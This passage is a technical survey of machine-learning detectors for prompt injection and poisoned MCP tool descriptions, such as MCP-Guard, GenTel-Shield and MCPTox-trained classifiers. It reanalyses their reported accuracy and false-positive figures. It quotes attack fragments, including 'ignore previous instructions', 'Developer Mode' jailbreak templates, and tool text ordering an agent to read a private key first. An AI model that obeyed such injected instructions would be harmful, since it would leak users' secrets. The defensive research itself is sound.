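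Moving the threshold can't fix a classifier that scores some benign texts as high as malicious ones. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that two fine-tuned injection detectors did well on texts like their training data but blocked many hard negatives. About a third of the benign texts they wrongly blocked scored above 0.9, and no threshold brought the false-positive rate on hard negatives down to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95.

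The validation texts must also resemble the traffic the classifier will receive. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 30.1% of benign tool outputs from an agent benchmark. An operator who had checked the threshold only on web pages would have missed the high false-positive rate on tool outputs.

### Which weights to change

Developers can choose from four main designs. The counts below are for an encoder with about 110 million weights and 768-number embeddings, and the last column refers to the cases from the log example.

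| Design | Weights that training changes | Where it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a frozen encoder | The head's 769 | Purpose is encoded but weak |
| Full fine-tuning | All 110 million and the head's | Purpose is weak or not encoded |
| Partial fine-tuning | Often under 1% of the encoder's, and the head's | Purpose is weak, or a small change to the encoder can recover it |
| Contrastive fine-tuning, then a head or prototypes | Usually all 110 million, then the head's or none | Purpose is weak or not encoded, and labelled examples are few |

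None of the four helps when a benign and a malicious text are identical.

**Frozen encoder.** The usual training loss for a head is binary cross-entropy. For $N$ texts with labels $y_i$ (1 for malicious, 0 for benign) and scores $p_i$, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i)\right]$$

For a malicious text, only the first term counts. A score of 0.30 gives a loss of $-\log 0.30 = 1.20$, and a score of 0.90 gives 0.11. The slope of the loss with respect to $w \cdot e + b$ is $p - y$, which has a magnitude of 0.70 for the first text and 0.10 for the second. Texts that the head still gets wrong therefore have more influence on the weights during training.

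Since the encoder doesn't change, the program can compute every embedding once, store it and train the head in seconds. If purpose changes the embedding only slightly, as in the log example, the head just has to give that difference a large weight. A bigger head can also use combinations of features, which helps if, for instance, deleting logs and mentioning secrecy are each innocent alone but malicious together. The head in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* has two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units, and about 560,000 weights.

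**Full fine-tuning** uses the same loss to train the encoder as well as the head. The error passes back through the head to the embedding, and each step moves the embeddings of malicious texts along $w$ and those of benign texts in the opposite direction. Every layer contributes to the embedding, so training adjusts the weights of all of them.

Fine-tuning can add a distinction that the original embedding lacks. The two requests about logs contain different words, and even if the unadapted encoder discards that difference, fine-tuning can change its layers so that the phrase "so nobody sees the login" shifts the embedding. Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Guard*, chose this design for tool descriptions because their data differed so much from E5's pretraining data.

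When all 110 million of an encoder's weights are adjusted on a few thousand examples, it can memorise the examples or amplify a shortcut that was barely present in its original embeddings. Adjusting the weights in small steps reduces both problems. The learning rate sets the step size, and 2e-5 is a common choice.

A developer can partially fine-tune a model by training only the upper layers, or by keeping all the original weights fixed and training small additions. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of addition: adapters, which are small networks inserted between the existing layers, and learned vectors that rescale the network's internal activations.

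Another widely used method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, to give $W + BA$. For a 768-by-768 matrix and a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 12,288 weights, compared with 589,824 in $W$. Doing this for two matrices in each of 12 layers adds about 295,000 weights, or 0.3% of the number in the encoder.

Training fewer weights should make it harder for the model to memorise the training set, and several classifiers can share one copy of the encoder. It also matters which layers are changed. If the lower layers discard the words about nobody seeing the login, training only the upper layers will not recover them, but adding trainable weights to every layer might. Developers disagree about how many weights this task needs.

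**Contrastive fine-tuning** uses the labels to rearrange the embedding space before the developer trains a classification head. Tunstall and colleagues introduced this method for text classification in 2022 as SetFit. The developer pairs training texts, giving a pair the target 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't, and trains the encoder so that the cosine similarity of each pair approaches its target. The developer then embeds the original texts with the tuned encoder and trains a logistic-regression head on those embeddings.

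Pairing produces more training examples from a small dataset, since 16 labelled texts make 120 different pairs. With eight examples per class, SetFit on MPNet averaged 62.3 over five datasets, while direct fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large, an encoder three times the size, averaged 43.0. With 64 examples per class, the scores were 75.3 and 69.7. The spam email dataset is probably the closest to malicious intent. On that dataset, SetFit scored 90.1 and RoBERTa-large 85.0 with eight examples per class, but the scores were 96.1 and 95.9 with 64. The evidence for SetFit is therefore strongest where labels are very scarce, and a team with thousands of labelled tool descriptions may gain little from it.

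SetFit's targets are rather strict. Two benign texts about logs and invoices should have a cosine of 1, although they have nothing in common except being benign. Su (2022), in *CoSENT (1)*, proposed a loss that only compares pairs with each other, and Huang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *CoSENT*, developed it further. For a batch with same-label pairs $P$ and cross-label pairs $Q$, it is

$$L = \log\left(1 + \sum_{p \in P}\sum_{q \in Q} e^{\lambda(s_q - s_p)}\right)$$

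where $s$ is a pair's cosine similarity and $\lambda$ is a scale, normally 20. The loss is low when every same-label pair is more similar than every cross-label pair, whatever the actual values.

In the log example, the cosine is 0.04 between the benign texts $a$ and $c$ (old logs and the March invoice) and 0.92 between the benign $a$ and the malicious $b$. With just these two pairs, the exponent is $20 \times (0.92 - 0.04) = 17.6$, and the loss is also about 17.6. The loss would fall to 0.69 if the two cosines were equal, and to about 0.00005 if the same-label pair's cosine were 0.5 higher than the other pair's. Training on this loss therefore moves $a$ and $b$ apart.

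It does so only if the batch contains such a pair. If the cross-label pair is $a$ and $d$, the malicious request about invoices, its cosine is −0.04 and the loss is 0.18. The force on the embeddings is then about a sixth as strong, and it acts on two texts that were already far apart. Random pairing will mostly produce pairs like this one, so the batches here also need malicious and benign texts on the same subject.

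CoSENT also avoids a setting that matters a lot when sentences with opposite meanings look alike. An older contrastive loss pushes a negative pair apart until its cosine similarity falls to a fixed limit. On PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that often differ only in word order, Huang and colleagues raised that limit from −1 to 0.9, and the correlation with human labels rose from 6.5 to 75.2 (on a scale to 100). CoSENT with a base-size BERT scored 74.6, so it did no better than the tuned loss, but it had no limit to tune. *Losses*, a documentation page for the popular Sentence Transformers library, recommends CoSENT over the loss that SetFit used, based on what it calls anecdotal experiments.

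After contrastive training, a developer can skip the head and use prototypes. Qiu and Li group the harmful training embeddings into clusters of nearby vectors and take each cluster's average as a prototype, then do the same for the benign ones. For a new text, $d_h$ and $d_b$ are the cosine distances (1 minus the cosine similarity) to the nearest harmful and nearest benign prototype, and the score is

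$$p = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T} + e^{-d_b/T}}$$

With distances of 0.2 and 0.6 and a temperature $T$ of 0.1, $p$ is 0.98. Using several prototypes per class makes sense because attacks have little in common, and the average of a key theft and a log deletion may not resemble either. The method uses only the distances and has no learned weights to amplify a weak purpose coordinate, so it depends more on the contrastive step than a linear head does. That step also raised a linear head's accuracy by 3.75 to 12.59 percentage points on Qiu and Li's four benchmarks.

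### GenTel-Shield

Li and colleagues made GenTel-Shield in 2024 by fine-tuning multilingual E5 on their expert-labelled jailbreak prompts and ordinary requests. It is a forerunner of the classifiers now used on tool text.

Researchers had seen attackers evade detectors by adding meaningless characters or deleting words, so they made altered copies of the training texts. They replaced words with synonyms, inserted words at random, swapped words or deleted them. They also used a language model to paraphrase texts. These copies teach the classifier to give "ignore all the previous instructions" and "ignore previous all instructions" the same label, but they don't add new kinds of attack.

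Li and colleagues trained GenTel-Shield in batches of 32 texts, with a learning rate that rose to 2e-5 over the first 500 steps and then declined. They limited the size of each update and penalised large weights to reduce overfitting. The paper does not name the loss function or specify which weights were changed. It calls the training set a "text-pair dataset", which could mean pairs of texts, as in contrastive training, or texts paired with labels. It is therefore unclear which of the four designs GenTel-Shield uses.

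GenTel-Bench, the benchmark built for the test, contains 84,812 attacks and about as many benign prompts. Many of the attacks combine a harmful question with a template, such as an order to simulate a "Developer Mode" without content rules. Attacks in another category, goal hijacking, replace the model's assigned task with the attacker's.

| Test set | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
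| GenTel-Bench, jailbreaks | 97.63% | 98.04% | 97.34% |
| GenTel-Bench, goal hijacking | 96.81% | 99.44% | 94.19% |
| 1,405 jailbreaks and 9,500 ordinary instructions from two other datasets | 97.26% | 99.57% | 82.68% |

GenTel-Shield had the highest accuracy of the eight detectors in all three tests, although WhyLabs LangKit had a slightly higher F1 on attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions (99.34% versus 97.89%). Li and colleagues also translated the attacks into five languages. GenTel-Shield's accuracy on jailbreaks was close to 100% in Chinese, Japanese, French and Spanish, but ProtectAI did better on goal hijacking in French, Spanish and German.

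In the row for the other datasets, accuracy is almost the same as on GenTel-Bench, but GenTel-Shield missed about one attack in six. Accuracy stays high despite these misses because 87% of the texts in that test are benign. There is no result for E5 before fine-tuning, so the comparison with other companies' detectors can't separate the effect of the training from that of the encoder or the data.

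GenTel-Shield classified prompts rather than tool calls. Its benign examples were requests that people make to chatbots, and none of its tests included a tool description, an argument or a tool result. A tool description that tells the agent to call another tool first, whether poisoned or benign, would have been unlike the text it was trained on.

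## Experiments that fine-tune the model on tool descriptions

Two groups have fine-tuned encoders on tool descriptions. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned E5 for MCP-Guard, a security proxy that sits between an agent's host and its MCP servers, and reached 96% accuracy. Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, fine-tuned BERT and reached 100%. Each group randomly split one collection of descriptions into training and test sets, so the scores depend a lot on how it assembled that collection.

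### MCP-Guard and its benchmark

MCP-Guard has three stages. Stage 1 uses pattern detectors to search for paths to sensitive files (such as `.ssh/` and `/etc/passwd`), SQL and shell commands, phrases like "ignore previous", and an `<IMPORTANT>` tag that can carry hidden instructions. If a high-risk pattern matches, the proxy blocks the text immediately. Stage 2 is multilingual E5 with a classification head. Stage 3 prompts a general-purpose language model to label the description "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure".

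To train and test it, Xing and colleagues built MCP-AttackBench, a collection of 70,448 attacks.

| Kind of attack | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 68,172 | 38 templates from GenTel-Bench, combined with 1,837 instructions by GPT-4 |
| Attacks tailored to particular tools | 1,028 | Descriptions of real MCP tools |
| Command and SQL injection | 647 | Public lists of attack strings |
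| Prompt injection | 326 | GPT-4, from a few examples |
| Data exfiltration | 147 | GPT-4, from a few examples |
| Imitated tool names and `<IMPORTANT>` tags | 128 | Built for the benchmark |

Jailbreaks make up 97% of the collection, but many of them repeat the same templates and instructions. Combining every template with every instruction would give 69,806 texts, and filtering removed only about 1,600 of them.

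The experiments used far less data than the full benchmark contains, with 2,153 attacks and 3,105 benign descriptions from a public corpus of MCP tools. The six threat families the paper lists for these attacks do not include jailbreaks. The benchmark's other categories contain 2,276 attacks in total, so the attacks used could come almost entirely from those categories. If so, the result provides little evidence about jailbreaks, but it is more relevant to tool text than the full benchmark would suggest.

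Xing and colleagues used 80% of the descriptions for training and 20% for testing, with the same mix of attack types in each set. Attacks that GPT-4 wrote from the same few examples, or that came from the same list of shell commands, could therefore appear in both sets. The researchers removed near-duplicates, defined as texts with an E5 cosine similarity above 0.95, and had people review the samples. But a classifier can still learn patterns specific to a source from texts below that threshold.

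Most of the benign descriptions presumably came from tool developers, while many of the attacks came from GPT-4 or lists of attack strings. The 1,028 tailored attacks best guard against a classifier that recognises these sources rather than malicious intent, because they started from the same kind of text as the benign examples. The researchers also placed the attacks in the JSON fields of tool entries, which should make them look more like real tools if the benign entries have the same format.

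Small differences in how texts are packaged can have a large effect on detection. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, examined the 5,000 texts they had used to test their own defence, CASCADE. About two-thirds of the texts were in one of five fixed wrappers, and the wrapper alone identified the label. Adding wrappers to the same texts raised the share of attacks CASCADE detected from 86% to 98% and lowered its false-positive rate from 21.2% to 3.2%. A classifier given only the packaging of the MCP-AttackBench texts would be a useful baseline for E5.

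### From 65% to 96%

Fine-tuning all of E5's weights raised its accuracy from 65.37% to 96.01%. The published results include precision (96.65%), recall (93.52%) and F1 (95.06%) but no false-positive rate, as Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş point out. The rate can be worked out, though, because a fifth of the data is about 431 attacks and 621 benign descriptions, and these counts reproduce all four percentages to two decimal places:

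| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 404 | 28 | 432 |
| Benign | 14 | 607 | 621 |

The false-positive rate is about 2.3% (14 of 621 benign texts). Given the sample size, the true rate for similar descriptions could plausibly be between roughly 1.3% and 3.8%.

A program that labeled every case benign would be right in 621 of the 1,053 cases, or 59%. The starting accuracy of 65.37% is only about six points higher. If one description in 100 were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 97% to about 30%.

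The 65.37% baseline doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers on these 1,053 cases, since 688 would give 65.34% and 689 would give 65.43%. The researchers may have measured it on a different set. On all 5,258 descriptions, 3,437 correct answers would give 65.37%, but this is weak evidence, because about half of all two-decimal percentages are possible with that many texts.

It is also unclear how E5's embeddings were turned into labels before fine-tuning. If this was done by a head with random weights, its accuracy would be almost no evidence of what the embeddings contain. A nearest-neighbour lookup and a head trained on the frozen embeddings would each measure something different. For its starting model, the paper's first version cites the work that introduced GenTel-Shield, so the baseline may instead be that detector, already trained on chatbot prompts and now applied to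 tool descriptions.

Xing and colleagues don't report a result for a trained head on frozen E5, so their published figures don't show how much of the gain came from changing the encoder. If such a head reached 90%, changing the encoder would account for 6 of the 30.6 points gained, and the labelled examples and the head for the rest. If it reached only 70%, changing the encoder would account for about 26 points.

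Another weakness of the split is that it left no untouched texts for a final test. The paper reports its final results on the same 20% that it describes as validation data. The first keyword settings for the Stage 1 rules raised too many false alarms, and the researchers then refined the keywords and measured the rules again on the full validation set. If they used the validation errors to choose the new keywords, the rules' score is too favourable. They may have chosen E5's training settings in the same way.

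### Rules, E5 and language-model judges

Xing and colleagues ran the three stages separately and together and compared them with other scanners. The percentages and times below are theirs, and the counts are calculated from the percentages, as before.

| Method | Attacks caught, of 432 | False alarms, of 621 | Precision | Recall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 168 | 4 | 97.67% | 38.89% | 1.8 ms |
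| Fine-tuned E5 | 404 | 14 | 96.65% | 93.52% | 55 ms |
| Rules, then E5 | 406 | 17 | 95.98% | 93.98% | 49 ms |
| Llama 3 8B as judge | 177 | 4 | 97.79% | 40.97% | 168 ms |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 419 | 36 | 92.09% | 96.99% | 788 ms |
| All three stages, with Llama 3 8B | 427 | 36 | 92.22% | 98.84% | 91 ms |
| All three stages, with GPT-4o-mini | 430 | 40 | 91.49% | 99.54% | 506 ms |
| MCP-Scan, with GPT-4o-mini | 370 | 1 | 99.73% | 85.65% | 613 ms |

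The rules miss three attacks in five. Their average recall was 98.6% in separate tests, but each rule was tested only on the type of attack it was written for. For example, the rule that searches for `<IMPORTANT>` tags scored 100% on the benchmark's `<IMPORTANT>`-tag attacks.

E5 catches more than twice as many attacks as the rules, with ten more false alarms. Running the rules before E5 catches two more attacks and raises three more false alarms. It also saves 6 ms per text, because texts that the rules block never reach E5. If almost all texts were benign, this saving would disappear, because nearly every text would pass through both stages, taking about 57 ms, slightly longer than E5 alone.

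E5 took 55 ms, which was about 14 times faster than GPT-4o-mini but about a hundred times slower than the half millisecond per sentence that Reimers and Gurevych reported for Sentence-BERT. Longer texts, a different encoder and processing one text at a time could all contribute to this gap, and such differences make it hard to apply speed claims for small classifiers to other setups.

E5 and GPT-4o-mini were close in accuracy, with 1,011 and 1,004 correct answers. GPT-4o-mini caught 15 more attacks but raised 22 more false alarms. E5 learned from about 4,200 labelled examples from the same collection, while GPT-4o-mini received no examples and only a short instruction that did not define "malicious". GPT-4o-mini might have done better with a better prompt. Telling which model ranks the texts better would require E5's recall at other thresholds.

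The other judges' results varied widely. TinyLlama caught 14% of the attacks, and Gemma 7B flagged 593 of the 621 benign descriptions. All eight judges date from 2025 or earlier, and six have at most 13 billion weights, so the experiment does not show how current language models would compare with a fine-tuned encoder.

MCP-Scan, an open-source scanner from Invariant Labs, caught 86% of the attacks and raised only one false alarm. It may be the best option in the table for an operator who receives few attacks and strongly wants to avoid false alarms, even though E5 has higher accuracy. E5 might have matched it with a stricter threshold.

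Xing and colleagues emphasise that the full pipeline beats the language models on their own, with an average F1 of 89.1 versus 65.7 across the eight models. E5 is a more useful baseline, and its accuracy of 96.01% is higher than the full pipeline's average of 89.63%. The pipeline gets as many cases right as E5 with GPT-4o-mini, and one more than E5 with Llama 3.

The third stage mostly trades missed attacks for false alarms. Adding GPT-4o-mini to the first two stages catches 24 more attacks and raises 23 more false alarms. That looks worthwhile when 41% of the texts are malicious, but if one description in 100 were malicious, each additional attack caught would bring about 66 additional false alarms. An operator could also catch more attacks by lowering E5's threshold, which takes no extra time. Justifying the third stage would therefore require comparing the pipeline with E5 at a threshold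 that also produces 40 false alarms.

### When MCP-Guard consults the language model

The description of the third stage differs between versions of the paper. In version 1, the language model classifies a text independently of the earlier stages, and its answer is final if it is "safe" or "unsafe". E5's score decides the result only if the answer is "unsure". In version 4, the proxy uses the language model only when E5's score is ambiguous, for example between 0.45 and 0.55. In the abstract in the ACL proceedings, the language model combines the signals from the earlier stages, which is hard to reconcile with the independent classification in version 1.

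These differences affect the system's cost. According to Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, MCP-Guard's developers state that more than 90% of traffic bypasses the language model, but report no measured rate. CASCADE, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's own system, also consults a language model only in doubtful cases, and did so for 32.6% of requests.

Versions 1 and 4 contain the same results for the full pipeline, and those results don't fit a 90% bypass rate. If GPT-4o-mini had judged 10% of the texts at 788 ms each, the average time would have been about 128 ms. The reported average of 506 ms implies that GPT-4o-mini judged more than half of them, assuming a call takes as long inside the pipeline as outside it.

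The increase in false alarms supports the same conclusion. There were 17 without the language model and 259 with Llama 2 13B as the judge. Under version 4's rule, the language model can change the outcome only for texts in the ambiguous band, so at least 242 benign descriptions, 39% of the total, would have scored in that band. That would be strange for a classifier that is 96% accurate, unless the band was much wider than the one in the example.

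Version 1's rule fits the reported counts only with an extra assumption, such as that Llama 3 often answered "unsure" or that the proxy often skipped it. Llama 3 alone caught 177 attacks and the rules caught 168, so together they could account for at most about 345 of the 427 attacks caught by the pipeline with Llama 3. E5 must have decided at least 82 of those cases. This doesn't affect the results for E5 alone, but anyone reproducing the full pipeline would have to guess the rule that connects its last two stages.

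### Perfect scores on 142 descriptions

Mattsson and colleagues trained on a smaller collection of 1,440 tool descriptions. All 485 attacks came from MCPTox, the tool-poisoning benchmark by Wang and colleagues. To find benign descriptions, the researchers wrote a program to search code repositories for tool definitions. They chose popular servers from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Atlassian, and read each description to check that it contained no attack.

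The researchers set aside 142 descriptions for the final test, 94 benign and 48 malicious. They translated every training text into Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, then back into English. To avoid near-duplicates, they kept only the back-translations with a similarity score below 0.8. Adding these enlarged the training set from about 1,000 texts to nearly 4,000. Setting the test texts aside first kept back-translated paraphrases of them out of the training data.

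The comparison included three trained classifiers: BERT with all its weights fine-tuned; a BiLSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text word by word in both directions; and a support vector classifier (SVC), which uses word frequencies and no neural network. Pattern rules from Cisco's MCP Scanner served as a baseline.

| Method | Attacks caught, of 48 | False alarms, of 94 | Accuracy |
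|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 2 | 16 | 56.34% |
| Cisco's rules | 10 | 6 | 69.01% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 48 | 0 | 100% |
| BiLSTM | 48 | 0 | 100% |
| SVC on word frequencies | 48 | 0 | 100% |

BERT before fine-tuning scored below the 66% that always answering "benign" would achieve. Its precision and recall show that it flagged only 18 of the 142 texts, although the paper's discussion of the confusion matrix at one point describes it as flagging almost everything. Pretrained BERT has no classification head for this task, and an untrained head gives more or less arbitrary answers. Its score, like MCP-Guard's 65.37%, is therefore a poor measure of what the original embeddings contained.

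The SVC's perfect score is the most informative result in the table. Its input is a long vector with one number for each word in the vocabulary. In the simplest version of the method, called TF-IDF, the number for word $w$ is

$$x_w = \text{tf}(w)\,\log\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}$$

where $\text{tf}(w)$ is how often the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of training texts and $\text{df}(w)$ is the number of those texts that contain the word. Suppose that "must" is in 100 of 1,000 training descriptions. A new description that uses it twice gets the value $2 \times \log 10$, or 4.6. If every description contains "the", its value is always 0.

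Mattsson and colleagues chose a linear SVC, which multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. With single-word counts as input, "the snake bites the tiger" and "the tiger bites the snake" get the same score. A classifier that ignores word order can't determine who is supposed to do what, or whether a request makes sense in context. If it still separates every attack from every benign description, word choice is enough to solve the test, and a perfect score for BERT is no evidence that BERT uses anything more.

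Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score may mean the task is relatively trivial, and when they measured cosine similarity between the classes, benign descriptions were clearly separate from all types of attack. But they also conclude that no definitive features identify an attack, that the models rely on the context of the whole description, and that existing rules are therefore largely obsolete. The SVC's result contradicts their claim that the models rely on context.

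The comparison with Cisco's rules was also uneven. The researchers left the rules unmodified but trained the classifiers on hundreds of MCPTox attacks. The rules' recall of 21% is lower than that of the rules in MCP-Guard (39%) and in Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner (44%), but each set of rules faced different attacks. All three missed more than half of the attacks, so fixed patterns seem weak against tool poisoning. A leave-one-dataset-out test would show whether the trained classifiers do better than the rules on attacks from datasets they weren't trained on.

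The two classes are probably easy to separate partly because they come from different sources. Wang and colleagues produced the MCPTox attacks by giving GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 example attacks of three kinds, then checking and editing the output. Developers at many organisations wrote the benign descriptions. Any pattern typical of the two models' output, or any phrase copied from the examples, could therefore predict the label. A harder test would include benign descriptions that the same models wrote for the same servers.

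The random split makes this worse. MCPTox contains several attacks for each server, and most follow one of three patterns, so a test attack will often closely resemble attacks in the training set. Even for texts like these, 142 test cases leave some uncertainty. With no misses among 48 attacks, the true miss rate could still be as high as 6%, and with no false alarms among 94 benign texts, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%.

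### Attack types and influential words

In a second experiment, Mattsson and colleagues had the classifiers also name the type of attack, with ten malicious classes and one benign class. The SVC was right in 91.55% of cases, fine-tuned BERT in 88.73% and the BiLSTM in 76.06%. Most of the correct answers were for benign descriptions, which all three classifiers labelled perfectly, so their accuracy on the 48 attacks alone was lower.

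| Classifier | Correct, of 142 | Correct type, of the 48 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SVC on word frequencies | 130 | 36 (75%) |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 126 | 32 (67%) |
| BiLSTM | 108 | 14 (29%) |

The BiLSTM assigned the wrong type to 34 attacks but never confused an attack with a benign description. The SVC did so once, when it classified an attack that leaks private data as benign. Detecting an attack was evidently much easier than identifying its type. This would make sense if the attacks share a style. For example, the `security_check` description and an attack that deletes a file can have the same trigger and excuse, and differ only in the action.

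The SVC's lead over BERT here is four cases, too few to show that counting words works better. When the researchers merged five malicious classes with similar wording into one, BERT got 139 cases right and the SVC got 136. The merger removed many of the hardest distinctions, so these higher scores are for an easier task.

To find which words influenced BERT in the two-class task, the researchers combined each word's input vector with the gradient of the model's output, which measures how much the output would change if that vector changed slightly. "Must", "should" and "will" were among the words that pushed the prediction most strongly towards malicious. "Get", "list", "about" and "details" pushed it towards benign. "Delete" and "execute" sound more dangerous but were not among the most influential words.

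Two of these words may come directly from the examples in the MCPTox prompts, since language models tend to repeat the wording of examples they imitate. According to one example, the agent "MUST FIRST READ" a private key before using the tool; according to another, it "must read" the key before any file operation; and according to the third, failing to redirect an email "will crash the system".

Relying on "must" is only partly a shortcut, because a poisoned description has to get the agent to do something, and an order is an obvious way to do that. But developers of ordinary tools also give orders. A description might tell the agent that it must call `list_accounts` first to obtain a valid account number. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner raised most of its false alarms on instructions like this, and a classifier that relies on "must" could easily do the same. It could also miss an attacker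 who writes "the key is normally read first" instead. The 142 test descriptions included no set of benign orders or politely worded attacks to measure either error.

Mattsson and colleagues also built one of their best models into a program that intercepts tool calls. When the agent selects a tool, the program classifies that tool's description and allows or blocks the call. In MCPTox, however, the poisoned tool never runs, so even a perfect classifier would be given only a legitimate tool's harmless description, and the program would allow the call. To catch these attacks, the program would have to classify every description in the server's catalogue before the model reads any of them.

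## Experiments that leave the embedding model unchanged

Xing and colleagues raised E5's accuracy on tool descriptions from 65% to 96% by fine-tuning it, but they published no result for a classifier trained on the original embeddings. Other researchers have kept the encoder frozen and trained only the classifier.

### Early experiments on prompts

In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, Ayub and Majumdar (2024) classified prompts written for chatbots. They merged six public datasets into 467,057 different prompts, 23.5% of them labelled malicious, and embedded every prompt with three off-the-shelf models. They then trained logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost classifiers on 80% of the prompts. Random forest and XGBoost both combine many decision trees, each of which sorts texts by a series of cut-offs on single coordinates of the embedding. A random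 forest grows its trees independently and pools their answers, while XGBoost adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier trees.

| Embedding model | Numbers per embedding | Logistic regression, AUROC | XGBoost, AUROC | Random forest, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 0.637 | 0.726 | 0.764 |
| GTE-large | 1,024 | 0.612 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| MiniLM | 384 | 0.608 | 0.687 | 0.730 |

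The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of embedding model. Ayub and Majumdar had expected trees to do better because two-dimensional plots of the embeddings showed no clear boundary between the classes. The scores support that conclusion, but the plots are weak evidence for it. The two directions in one set of plots captured only about a quarter of the variation in the embeddings, and they would not have included a purpose axis as small as the one in the log example.

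For their best classifier, the random forest on OpenAI's embeddings, they also report a precision of 0.867 and a recall of 0.870. These can't be figures for the malicious prompts, because the AUROC would then have to be at least 0.83. They do fit if they are averages over both classes, weighted by size, and if the AUROC comes from the classifier's yes-or-no answers rather than its scores. In that case, the weighted recall is the same as accuracy, and the AUROC is the average of the true recall $r$ and one minus the false-positive rate $f$:

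$$0.235\,r + 0.765\,(1 - f) = 0.870, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(r + 1 - f) = 0.764$$

The solution is $r \approx 0.56$ and $f \approx 0.036$, which also reproduces the reported precision almost exactly. So the random forest probably caught 56% of the malicious prompts and flagged 3.6% of the benign ones. Its AUROC would probably have been higher if calculated from the scores.

The same problem affects the comparison with four fine-tuned detectors from Hugging Face. The second version of ProtectAI's detector has a listed recall of 99.1%, a precision of 0.758 and an AUROC of 0.511. These figures are consistent only if the recall is for benign prompts, which would mean that the detector missed about 97% of the malicious ones. The AUROCs are easier to compare, and the four detectors scored between 0.500 and 0.594, well below the random forest. But the forest was trained on 80% of the same collection,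 in which 97% of the prompts came from one dataset before duplicates were removed. The other detectors were trained elsewhere, so the result provides little evidence about whether freezing an encoder is better than fine-tuning it.

Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) of NVIDIA got a similar result with a random forest on Snowflake embeddings in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*. On their own test set, the random forest had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the best nearest-neighbour lookup, a technique the CASCADE defence also uses. Its F1 was 0.96 on JailbreakHub, which comes from the same research paper as most of the training prompts. On ToxicChat, which comes from another source, it missed 81% of the jailbreaks and its F1 fell to 0.28, while Meta's fine-tuned Prompt Guard scored 0.53.

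### From tool calls to a session vector

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on tool calls. Its detector classifies a whole session, meaning all the tool calls an agent makes during one task and their results. An earlier version of the paper called the system MCPShield, which is also the name of a different system in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026).

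For each call, the program embeds the arguments and the result separately with MiniLM, which gives 384 numbers for each, and joins them into a vector $x_i$ of 768 numbers. To turn a session of $n$ calls into one vector, it takes both the mean and the largest value in each dimension:

$$z = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \;;\; \max_i x_i\right]$$

The result has 1,536 numbers, whatever the length of the session. MiniLM reads only the first 512 characters of each text.

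Zavrak gave these session vectors to simple classifiers and to a small neural network. For comparison, Zavrak gave three graph neural networks the individual calls, with each call linked to the next one and to any later call whose arguments repeated part of its result. Each layer of a graph network updates a call's vector with information from the calls linked to it. This could help detect an agent that reads a private file and then emails the contents, since each call may look ordinary alone.

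Most of the sessions came from *RAS-Eval* (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025), a benchmark with 80 tasks, such as checking a calendar for events, and 3,802 attacks on those tasks. Each attack overwrites the arguments of one or more tool calls, their results, or both. Zavrak used 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, and kept the tasks in the training, validation and test sets separate. The figures below are averages over three runs.

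| Classifier on MiniLM embeddings | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| GraphSAGE, the best graph network | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Neural network without a graph | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.891 | 77.7% | 18.0% |

The links between calls helped little. Logistic regression, which received only the pooled vector, matched GraphSAGE, and both tree methods clearly beat them. The other two graph networks scored 0.902 and 0.891, about the same as the neural network without a graph.

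Text content mattered far more. With metadata alone (the tool names, the length of each result and a hash of the arguments, which changes arbitrarily with any edit), the AUROC was 0.640. This is unsurprising, since most attacks in RAS-Eval change what a call contains and not which tool it uses. Zavrak concludes that metadata is insufficient for any classifier, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the content results. The 0.640 is listed under GraphSAGE in one table and under a different graph network in another, and the standard deviation over three runs was 0.106. The paper also reports no metadata result for the tree methods that did best on content.

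Even XGBoost's false-positive rate would be a problem in live use. If 10 of 1,000 sessions were attacked, XGBoost would catch about nine of them and raise about 70 false alarms. The detector also classifies a session only after it has ended, when the agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file. Zavrak intends it for audits and incident investigations. To stop an attack, a classifier has to score each text as it arrives. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) describes such a design, in which a small head on a frozen language model, Qwen3-1.7B, scores each tool response before it reaches the agent's model.

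### What changes when tasks recur

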